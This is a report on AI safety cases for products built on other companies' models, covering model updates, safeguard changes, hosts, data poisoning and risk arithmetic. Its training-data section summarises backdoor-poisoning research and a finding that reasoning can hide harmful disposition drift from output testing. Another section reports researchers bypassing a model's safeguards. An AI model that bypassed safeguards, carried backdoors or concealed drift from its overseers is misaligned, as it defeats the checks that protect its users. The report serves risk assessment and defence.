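# Uncertainty that AI developers cannot bound or control in safety cases

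## What is a safety case, and which of its claims depend on other companies?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, usually for a regulator, and AI developers have recently begun to use them. The method is awkward to apply to most AI products because the company that sells the product rarely made the model inside it. It rents the model from a larger developer, adds software and data from other suppliers, and then has to argue that the whole product is safe, including parts that other companies can change suddenly. For some of those parts, no evidence sets an upper limit on the risk. The company therefore has to decide how to state these dependencies in its safety case and how much it can still claim about the product's safety.

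### The parts of a safety case

A much-quoted definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, which the UK Ministry of Defence applies to the equipment it buys. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online guidance for its project teams, quotes it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given ...". The claim covers only that application and environment. For example, a case that a tool is safe for planning track inspections on a suburban line does not show that the same tool is safe for dispatching trains.

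The top-level claim of a safety case is the statement about safety that everything else has to support. The writers divide it into sub-claims small enough to test. The evidence includes test results, analyses, service records and expert judgement. The argument is the reasoning that explains why a given test result bears on a sub-claim and why the sub-claims together are enough to support the top-level claim. The context specifies the application, the environment and the version of the system under discussion. An assumption is a statement that the writers take as true without arguing for it.

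In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models slightly differently, into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their sample objective is an exact top-level claim that the system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They place the burden of proof on the developer by treating a system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

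Newcomers to safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI framework for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning between them. Accurate test results can still leave a claim unsupported if the tests covered the wrong tasks. The paper also objects that most AI work treats the safety case as a document for launch day. In established practice, engineers start the safety case with the first design and revise it until the system is retired, which matters a good deal for products whose parts change after launch.

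### How the method reached AI

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators were moving away from detailed rules because they reasoned that such rules lag behind fast-changing industries. Instead, they set goals and left operators to show how they met them. Railways adopted the method after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988, and offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. High-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

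Safety cases have sometimes failed. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, the review of the loss highlighted how they can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues also concede that industries adopt safety cases because the idea seems sound, not because there is conclusive evidence that it works.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started using the method in 2024. Its researchers reasoned that tests showing a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe might not be enough once models grew stronger. They also wanted developers with different technical approaches to be able to make their own arguments. They thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more capable models, so they began with sketches.

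By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published policies for managing severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each policy covers a whole company, while a safety case covers one system. The leading developers differ in how far they commit to making safety cases.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the plainest commitment to writing safety cases. When a Google model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, the company adds a safety case to its risk assessment. An internal body must accept that assessment before the model is released externally. If the risk comes from automated AI research, the body must also accept it before high-risk internal use. Material changes to the safety case go back for review.

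Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model passed a certain threshold of ability in AI research (Anthropic, 2026, version history). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, instead recommends a "strong argument" for safety to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet that standard in some areas but does not bind itself to do so alone. It does commit to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to requiring a strong argument if it holds a clear lead with a highly capable model.

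OpenAI does not yet require safety cases, though it is moving towards doing so. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile a Safeguards Report that matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it and assesses the remaining risk. This report is close to a safety case, though it isn't called one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company plans to revise that framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says a framework to codify the practice is being prepared.

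All three companies are writing about models that they trained themselves. Buhl and colleagues also focus on developers that train their own models, and a footnote excludes firms that build products on those models. Yet even a frontier developer does not control everything its safety case depends on. Google, for instance, may take into account the capabilities and safeguards of other companies' public models, which those companies can change at will. A firm that did not train its model depends on other companies for much more of its safety case.

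### A maintenance assistant for railways

In an invented example, a company sells rail operators a maintenance planning assistant. When a depot planner asks which stretches of track need attention in the coming weeks, the assistant drafts a schedule from defect reports, inspection records and manuals. It does this with a large language model that another company built and runs on its own servers. A search tool from a different firm finds the relevant pages of the manuals. The company selling the assistant trained its own small program to rank defect reports by urgency, using old reports that a data vendor had labelled. The safety case's top-level claim is that the assistant has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a serious injury.

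The hosted model is an *upstream model*, a general-purpose AI model that one company makes and another builds into its product. The company that sells the assistant is the *integrator*, which builds a product from other firms' components and must argue that the product is safe. An *external dependency* is any part or service that the safety case relies on and another organisation controls.

A schedule can cause harm only if a crew follows it. It might postpone the repair of a cracked rail, so that a train derails, or send workers onto a line still open to traffic. The integrator's argument might rest on six claims.

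| Claim | Can the integrator check it? | Can the integrator enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis covers the ways in which a bad schedule could injure someone | Yes, with track engineers and accident records | Yes, it is the integrator's own work |
| Fixed rules in the integrator's code block schedules that exceed an inspection interval or put a crew on an open line | Yes, by testing | Yes |
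| The hosted model misreads safety-critical defects no more often in service than it did in testing | Only for the version it tested | **No** |
| The search tool returns the manual currently in force | Only by spot checks | **No** |
| The vendor's labels mark urgent defects as urgent | Yes, by relabelling a sample | Only by refusing a delivery |
| Planners read and correct each schedule before a crew acts on it | Only if the operator shares its logs | **No** |

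If all six claims hold, a bad schedule can injure someone only if the draft contains a dangerous error that the fixed rules do not cover and the planner misses. The integrator can test its own rules as much as it wants, but it cannot enforce the claims about the hosted model, the search tool and the planners, and each check shows only whether they hold at that time. The planners work for the customer, so an external dependency is not always a supplier. The labels are easier to control because the integrator keeps a copy of each delivered batch that nobody else can alter. Only the next delivery is outside its control.

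### Bounds and control

All of this involves two properties that need different remedies, so the single label "third-party risk" would be too broad. The classification below is a working tool for this subject and is not taken from any standard or paper.

Uncertainty is *bounded* when the evidence supports an upper limit on the probability or size of the harm, and *unbounded* when it supports no limit short of the worst case. Either kind can also be *externally controlled*, which means that another party can change the source of the uncertainty without the developer's consent, and sometimes without the developer's knowledge. For the maintenance assistant, the developer is the integrator.

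The program that ranks defect reports is an example of bounded uncertainty under the integrator's control. Suppose its engineers run the program on 3,000 urgent reports, picked at random from past years, and it ranks every one as urgent. A standard rule of thumb is that if there are no failures in *n* trials, the true failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, so here it is below 1 in 1,000. That figure holds only while new reports resemble the old ones, but the program itself runs on the integrator's servers and does not change after the test.

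An outage of the hosted model is bounded and externally controlled. The provider can have one at any time, and the integrator cannot prevent it. The integrator's design limits the harm, because during an outage the assistant shows no schedule and planners return to their earlier manual procedure, whose accident record the railway knows.

Unbounded uncertainty can also come entirely from a company's own work. Suppose the integrator adds a feature that drafts emergency schedules after floods. Floods on these lines have been too rare and too varied to supply test cases, so nobody can justify an upper limit on how often the feature would go wrong. The integrator still has complete control over the feature because it can switch it off at any time.

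When the provider silently puts a new version of the hosted model behind the same name, the resulting uncertainty is both unbounded and externally controlled. The new model may be better in nearly every respect and still misread one railway's abbreviation for a cracked rail, which the old model read correctly. It would repeat the mistake at every depot that uses the abbreviation. The fixed rules catch only the errors that their writers foresaw. Nobody has measured how well planners spot the errors of a model they have never used, and all of the integrator's test results come from the old version.

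Here, "unbounded" means that the integrator has no evidence that the risk from the new model is tiny, although it may well be. More testing can reduce the uncertainty about the ranking program, but no testing today can cover the new model because it does not exist yet.

### What an assumption can hide

A quick way to deal with the hosted model is to record an assumption that the provider does not change the model's behaviour. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the ministry's guidance on drawing safety arguments as diagrams, allows a similar approach. A project may record its link to another system as an assumption, and so argue that System A is safe with System B in a stated configuration.

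In defence work, though, there is often some support for the assumption. Where System B has its own safety case, projects following ASEMS should reconcile it with the larger system's case, partly to make sure that somebody has dealt with the assumptions. The integrator's assumption may be supported only by the provider's terms of service, yet both assumptions look the same on the diagram. A reviewer who works down the tree will ask for evidence beneath every claim, but can easily pass over an assumption because, by definition, it has none. Checking the logic won't reveal a false assumption either, because "If the model does not change, the assistant is safe" can be true even if the model changes every month.

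Some arithmetic shows how much can rest on the assumption. Suppose the assistant has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of causing a serious injury if the model keeps behaving as it did in testing, and a 1 in 100 chance if it does not. Write *q* for the chance that it does not. The overall chance is then

(1 − *q*) × 1/20,000 + *q* × 1/100.

If *q* is 1 in 10, the overall chance is roughly 1 in 1,000, ten times the target of 1 in 10,000, even though the integrator has made no mistake in the part of the case that it argued. To meet the target, *q* has to be no more than about 1 in 200, so the integrator has to be about 99.5 per cent sure that the model will go on behaving as it did. That is probably the hardest claim in the case, and it is in the only box that needs no evidence. The figure of 1 in 100 is invented, and nobody has a real figure for an untested model.

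The template in Buhl and colleagues carries a similar danger. It puts assumptions under scope, and its examples include assumptions about whether safeguards work, which readers often want to see argued. The sample does have an expiry condition that requires the developer to prepare a new safety case once improvements to the model exceed a stated margin. A developer can monitor this in a model it runs itself, but an integrator may never learn that the margin has been exceeded.

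ASEMS lists questions for projects that go ahead with gaps in their safety information, including who needs to know about each limitation, how anyone will enforce it, and whether several limitations might interact. The integrator cannot say how anyone will enforce the assumption about the hosted model. It would do better to state the assumption as a claim, name the provider that controls it, and admit that the evidence is missing. Safety engineers can, for example, record a specific reason for doubt (a *defeater*) and keep it on file as a *residual doubt* if they cannot remove it, or agree a *safety contract* that ties a component's guarantees to stated conditions. Whether a *q* of 1 in 200 is realistic for a hosted model depends on how often providers change their models in ways that affect a customer's product.

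## How do components controlled by others fail or change?

The integrator of the invented maintenance assistant could tolerate only about a 1 in 200 chance that the hosted model would stop behaving as it did in testing. Hosted models appear to change much more often than that. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which one company serves one model) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

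If the assistant's model changes at that rate, the integrator can keep *q* at 1 in 200 for a year only if no more than about 1 in 170 changes affects its product. That could be true, because many changes may be routine, such as a move to new hardware. But the integrator would need evidence for it, and a count of changes doesn't show how many matter for a railway.

### Hosted models

Some providers return each answer with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next words. Chauvin and colleagues sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour and compared one day's probabilities with the next day's. They counted a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level, so they probably missed smaller ones. But no provider confirmed any of the 37 changes they counted, and the test cannot distinguish a new model from new software running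 the same model. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The rate varied a lot between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none across 19 endpoints and a combined 6.9 years of observation. OpenAI's record is encouraging but short. By the same rule of thumb the integrator used for its ranking program, 6.9 years without a change gives an upper limit of about 0.43 changes per year. Lowering that limit to 1 in 200 per year would take about 600 combined years without a change.

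Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An integrator may well choose such a model because its developer cannot alter the files that customers already have. But the company that hosts the model can still compress it to save money or run it on different software, and keep selling it under the same name.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) gives an idea of how much an update can change a model's performance. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were, so guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. The June version called nearly every number composite and had mostly stopped working through the problem step by step, although the prompt told it to. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6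 to 76.2 per cent on the same questions. OpenAI offered both versions of GPT-4 under their own dates, so customers could have stayed with the March one for a while. These models are long out of date, but the study still shows that an update can make a model worse at some tasks.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that ChatGPT-5's behaviour reversed while its name stayed the same. They simulated 20-turn conversations in which a user voiced delusions or conspiracy theories. In an earlier run of the same 14 opening prompts, in August 2025, harmful behaviour such as flattery or encouraging a delusion outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. By early October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by roughly the same ratio. Fourteen prompts is a small sample, and the endpoint's name ended in "latest", so customers had reason to expect changes.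 But ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months, which makes a difference in test procedure a less likely explanation. The new behaviour was better, but a safety case that quoted the August results would have described a model that was no longer available.

An integrator can predict that a hosted model will change, but rarely when or how. If the provider sells dated versions, the integrator can stay on one until the provider retires it. The integrator can also rerun a fixed set of tests to detect changes after they happen. The assistant's fixed rules would also limit the harm after a change, but only from errors that the rules' writers foresaw.

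### Safeguards and tools

Providers also change the safeguards around a model, which can change which requests it answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, which are small AI systems that screen requests and block those that look dangerous. Blocked requests go to a less capable Claude model. Later that month, Anthropic trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier that also flagged more harmless coding requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In August it loosened the biology classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

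Anthropic announced both changes, and it notifies users when a classifier blocks a request. An integrator can log those notices and treat each substitute answer as coming from a different component. At launch, however, one safeguard did not notify users when it made the model less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Willison recounts the outcry in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. The model's published documentation included the policy, so a thorough reader could have known about it in advance, but a customer whose request triggered the safeguard by mistake would have seen only a poor answer.

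A tool can get worse while the model inside it stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its work had deteriorated. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes were responsible:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make the tool faster.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for an hour.
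- On 16 April it instructed the model to write less. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation.

Anthropic had reversed all three by 20 April, and customers who called its models directly, without the tool, had seen no change.

Anthropic had access to all the code, yet it needed more than a week to find the cause of the bug, and its own tests did not reproduce the complaints at first. Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away (InfoQ, 2026). So an integrator that keeps its logs can sometimes notice a decline that it cannot explain. Customers could also have reversed the cut in reasoning by choosing the higher setting, which was still available, but most kept the default.

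Some changes are deliberate abuse. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which someone deployed altered standing instructions to Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. According to xAI, rogue employees were responsible for two and a faulty update for the other. An integrator cannot foresee what a supplier's employee will do, but it can limit what the component is able to do, for example by letting the maintenance assistant draft schedules but never issue them.

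### Hosts

A model's developer also depends on whoever runs the servers, which is often another company. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In the worst hour, on 31 August, a routing error affected 16 per cent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

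Customers got the fix at different times. According to FAUN.dev's timeline, Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, but completed the fix on Google Cloud's service on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September. Anthropic closed the incident in its public record, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September. An integrator that bought Claude through Amazon and relied on that record would have considered the problem fixed a day before Anthropic completed the fix there.

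A safety case that names the model and its developer but not the host has a gap. Even the interface a customer uses can affect how a model behaves. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour in ChatGPT-4o through the programming interface as through the chat website, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. The integrator can address part of this in advance by testing through the host and interface its product will use. It should then treat a move to another host as a change of component, even if the model's name stays the same.

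### Training data

Flaws in training data can damage a model before an integrator receives it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds malicious documents to the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. The number of poisoned documents an attack needed hardly changed, although the largest training set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts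 a finished model to a task, where the number of poisoned documents needed also hardly changed with the amount of data.

The largest of these models was still small compared with today's leading ones. The experiments also measured how many documents an attack needs, not how easily an attacker could get them past a developer's filters. But if the pattern holds for purchased data, it weakens the check the integrator was relying on for its vendor's labels.

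Suppose the vendor delivers 100,000 labelled defect reports, 100 of which contain planted errors, and the integrator relabels 1,000 reports picked at random. The integrator has about a 37 per cent chance of missing all 100. If the delivery contains a million reports with the same number of planted errors, and the sample size stays the same, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. The person relabelling the sample must also recognise a planted error, which may look ordinary. The figures in this example are invented, and the researchers tested language models rather than small ranking programs like the integrator's.

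Testing the trained model may not reveal the problem either. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One of the models reasons in writing before it answers, and even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. A difference appeared at 90 per cent. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Measurements of the model's internal state showed the shift even when its answers did not, but customers of a hosted model cannot take such measurements.

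Kaplan caused the shift deliberately, in small models, so the result does not show how often a provider's routine update would hide such a shift. It is still a reason for integrators to test with reasoning both on and off, particularly since many operators shorten the reasoning to save money.

If the integrator learns later that a batch was bad, it can remove those reports from its own copy and retrain the program. Until then, it can limit the harm by having a person also read the reports that the program ranks as minor, though this uses up some of the time the program was supposed to save.

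### Withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic disabled it and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for every customer. The US government had ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the country. The order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Fortune (2026). Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

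The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Its customers still had to wait until 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, for general access to Fable 5. ISMS.online (2026) treated the episode as a supplier risk and advised companies to plan for losing an AI service as they would for losing any other critical supplier. The article wrongly states that only vetted organisations had access, which was true of Mythos 5 but not of Fable 5.

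Nobody outside the government could have predicted the date of the suspension, though everyone noticed it immediately. For the maintenance assistant, the suspension would be an outage, and planners would return to their manual procedure. That procedure may work for an afternoon but fail in the second week of a nineteen-day outage if the depot has since moved the people who knew it to other jobs.

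An integrator that hurriedly switches to a rival's model would replace a bounded risk with an unbounded one. Park and Shih (2026) warn in *Margin of Safety #48*, a blog post for an investment firm, that nobody is quite sure where competing models do better or worse than each other. Many customers lack the test data to find out. Park and Shih recommend that companies with critical applications test a fallback beforehand and rehearse the switch. This preparation also helps when a vendor discontinues a service for commercial reasons.

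### The Pentagon dispute

A customer can also lose a component because its supplier is in a dispute with a government. US defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

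Part of the dispute was whether a supplier could interfere with a model that the customer already relied on. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she also found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to its technology once it is in a national security system. The government's version of Claude runs on partner companies' platforms. It records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them and has no technical way to enforce its usage policy there.

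On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the other designation, siding with the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing functions the department considered necessary and authorised by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering its options, including further review.

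The rulings disagree more about what Anthropic is likely to do than about what it is able to do. A supplier with no access to an installed copy still decides how to train the next version, and a customer that wants to stay current will have to install it. The majority in Washington thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would abuse this control. The judge in California found no articulable basis for believing that it would, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, the majority's worry about design applies to nearly every AI supplier, and an integrator can account for it in a safety case without suspecting any particular supplier of bad faith.

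Defence contractors could no longer use products built on Claude for Pentagon work, however well those products had performed in tests. They had some warning, since newspapers had covered the disagreement in January and February. Only contractors who had already tested another model, or could do without one, could limit the harm.

### Why each company sees only its own part

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, explain why it is hard for an integrator to avoid surprises by gathering information from every supplier. Each company in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. When data crosses from one company's systems to another's, both lose track of part of its path. Some of that path may not exist until the product is running, because an AI agent can choose which outside services to call. Open-weight models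 help only a little, since the software around them can stay hidden.

Harm can also come from a combination of parts that each work as intended. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, a language model drafts a therapeutic reply, and a passing complaint becomes a formal report. Someone who tested only the language model would find nothing wrong with it.

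The same could happen at the railway. If the search tool returns an old edition of a manual, the hosted model may summarise it perfectly, and the schedule may comply with every fixed rule. The search company would record a successful search, and the model provider would record a normal request. The model provider knows what it changed and when but never sees the track, while the railway operator finds out which repairs came too late. The integrator, which has to write the safety case, may not learn about the model changes or the late repairs unless a contract obliges the other companies to report them.

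## How safe can a system be claimed to be when one risk has no known upper limit?

The integrator cannot enforce three assumptions in its safety case, which concern the hosted model, the search tool and the planners. It knows little about what would happen if one of these assumptions failed, but its top-level claim must include a single figure for yearly risk. The lowest figure it can defend follows from simple arithmetic.

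### Chance and lack of knowledge

Part of the uncertainty behind that figure is chance variation, which engineers call *aleatory* uncertainty. Even if the integrator knew that the assistant misreads exactly one defect report in 50,000, it could not predict which report the assistant would misread next. The rest is lack of knowledge, or *epistemic* uncertainty. The integrator does not know the rate and has to estimate it from tests. More testing narrows the estimate but does not reduce the chance variation.

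Software engineers took a long time to accept either kind of uncertainty, according to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Some used to argue that probability did not apply to software, because a program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time. Others replied that nobody knows in advance when such an input will arrive, and this view prevailed. But engineers continued to neglect doubts about their own assessments. When the paper appeared, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, set target failure rates without stating how confident an assessor had to be that a system met them.

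A single risk figure does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Suppose a railway has 100 depots, each with a yearly accident risk of 0.03. If the depots have accidents independently, about three will have one each year. If the 0.03 is instead the chance that a model update has made the assistant dangerous everywhere, most years will pass without an accident, but in a bad year all 100 depots will be in danger at once. The average can be the same in both cases, but a regulator would want to know which case applied.

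### Splitting the risk in two

The integrator has already split its risk in two for the hosted model, with an invented 1 in 100 for the case where the model changes. The same sum works for all its assumptions together. Let A be the statement that they all hold. In any year A is either true or false, so the chance of harm is the sum of the two cases, each weighted by how likely it is:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

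The upright bar means "given that". The integrator can estimate P(harm | A) from its tests and analyses, and may be able to justify a figure for P(A). If it has no evidence about what happens when A is false, the only upper limit it can defend for P(harm | not A) is 1, the maximum for any probability. The last term then becomes P(not A), and the integrator cannot claim a risk lower than that, however thorough its other work is.

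The equation is a standard result in probability. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies it to scientific arguments that might contain a mistake, with A standing for "the argument is sound". Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe given that flaw, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

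A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. They also examined a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. The analysis had about 30 steps and put the chance that the machine would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk the analysis had calculated.

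Two researchers found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be here to notice. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original. A flawed argument can therefore still reach a reassuring conclusion that is true, but nobody could have relied on this one beforehand.

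Ord and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk as raise it. They agree that this is true in general, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The second is that the reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out disaster completely. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The integrator can't use the second reply, because an update could plausibly cause a derailment by making the model misread a cracked rail.

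Safety engineers have reached the same formula. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a newly certified aircraft. Its safety case claims a one in a billion chance of catastrophe per flight, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the claim is right. If it is wrong, the assessor thinks the chance is no worse than one in a thousand. The upper limit on the overall chance of catastrophe per flight is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Proving a smaller figure without reducing the assessor's doubt would barely lower this limit.

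That example depends heavily on the limit of one in a thousand. An assessor might instead trust no upper bound below 1. Bishop and colleagues think that careful safety claims are usually not dangerously wrong, though they name the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as exceptions. They want companies and regulators to study how often such claims have failed, and how badly. That record could give the integrator a limit below 1.

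### What the integrator can claim

Suppose the integrator improves its product until the yearly risk is 0.00001 when all three assumptions hold, a tenth of its target of 0.0001. Suppose it can also justify a probability of at least 0.99 for each assumption. The chance that one or more of them fails is then at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.03. This sum is a safe upper limit even if the failures are connected. If they were independent, the chance would be 0.0297, which is hardly different. With no evidence about harm when an assumption fails, the result is

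P(harm) ≤ 0.00001 + 0.03 × 1 ≈ 0.03

That is about 300 times the target. The assistant's true risk may be well below the target, but the integrator has no evidence to support that claim. Even if the integrator removed all risk from its own part of the product, the limit would still be 0.03. To meet the target only by raising its confidence in the assumptions, it would have to be about 99.997 per cent sure of each one.

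*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in a small piece of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Only seven of its components needed a probability, but an assessor would have to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each to be 95 per cent confident in the piece's overall claim. A whole safety case has many more components. The 99.3 per cent figure assumes that all seven components are necessary, and separate lines of evidence for the same claim could lower it.

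### An independent barrier

The limit falls much faster if something contains the harm after an assumption has failed. Suppose the railway employs a separate inspection team. It checks the track with its own instruments, can stop traffic whatever the schedule says, and confirms that a line is closed before a crew steps onto it. If there is evidence that the team keeps the yearly risk to 0.001 even when an assumption has failed, the calculation becomes

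P(harm) ≤ 0.00001 + 0.03 × 0.001 = 0.00004

This is less than half the target, even though the integrator has learned nothing new about its suppliers. The safety claim now depends on whether the team catches a dangerous schedule, whoever wrote it, rather than on what the next version of the model will do, which nobody can know yet. The integrator could test the team now by giving it deliberately bad schedules, though a tester may not think of the mistakes that a future model would make.

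Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the 1990s, similarly relied on a second system. Its software-based protection system was required to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount that a review of the wider plant found 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler, hardware-based protection system for which engineers could make a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure for the software, and later testing supported it with high confidence.

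The barrier has to be truly independent of the part it guards. Suppose the inspection team starts using software to read its ultrasonic recordings, and that software runs on the same hosted model as the assistant. An update could then make the assistant postpone an urgent repair and also make the inspection software miss the crack. The integrator can no longer count on the barrier when the assumption about the hosted model fails, although it can for the other two:

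P(harm) ≤ 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01

The limit is now about 100 times the target and about 250 times what it was with the independent barrier. The system would stay within the target only if no more than about 1 in 500 assumption failures also disabled the barrier. The inspection software might come from a different company under a different name, so the integrator would have to ask what it runs on, and would need to ask the same about guards around AI components.

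Separate arguments can support each other in the same way. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for making three arguments in sequence. Physics suggests that such black holes would decay. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then the survival of stars struck by cosmic rays would be evidence against the danger. If that reasoning failed too, calculations and observations of dense stars would still put an upper limit on how fast a black hole could grow. A single mistake would invalidate all three arguments only if it were in a theory they shared.

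### What failure-free trials can show

The integrator can use testing to learn more about a component that stays the same. The rule of thumb it used for its ranking program is often called the rule of three. If a component fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the rule's upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. So 30,000 failure-free trials give an upper limit of about 0.0001.

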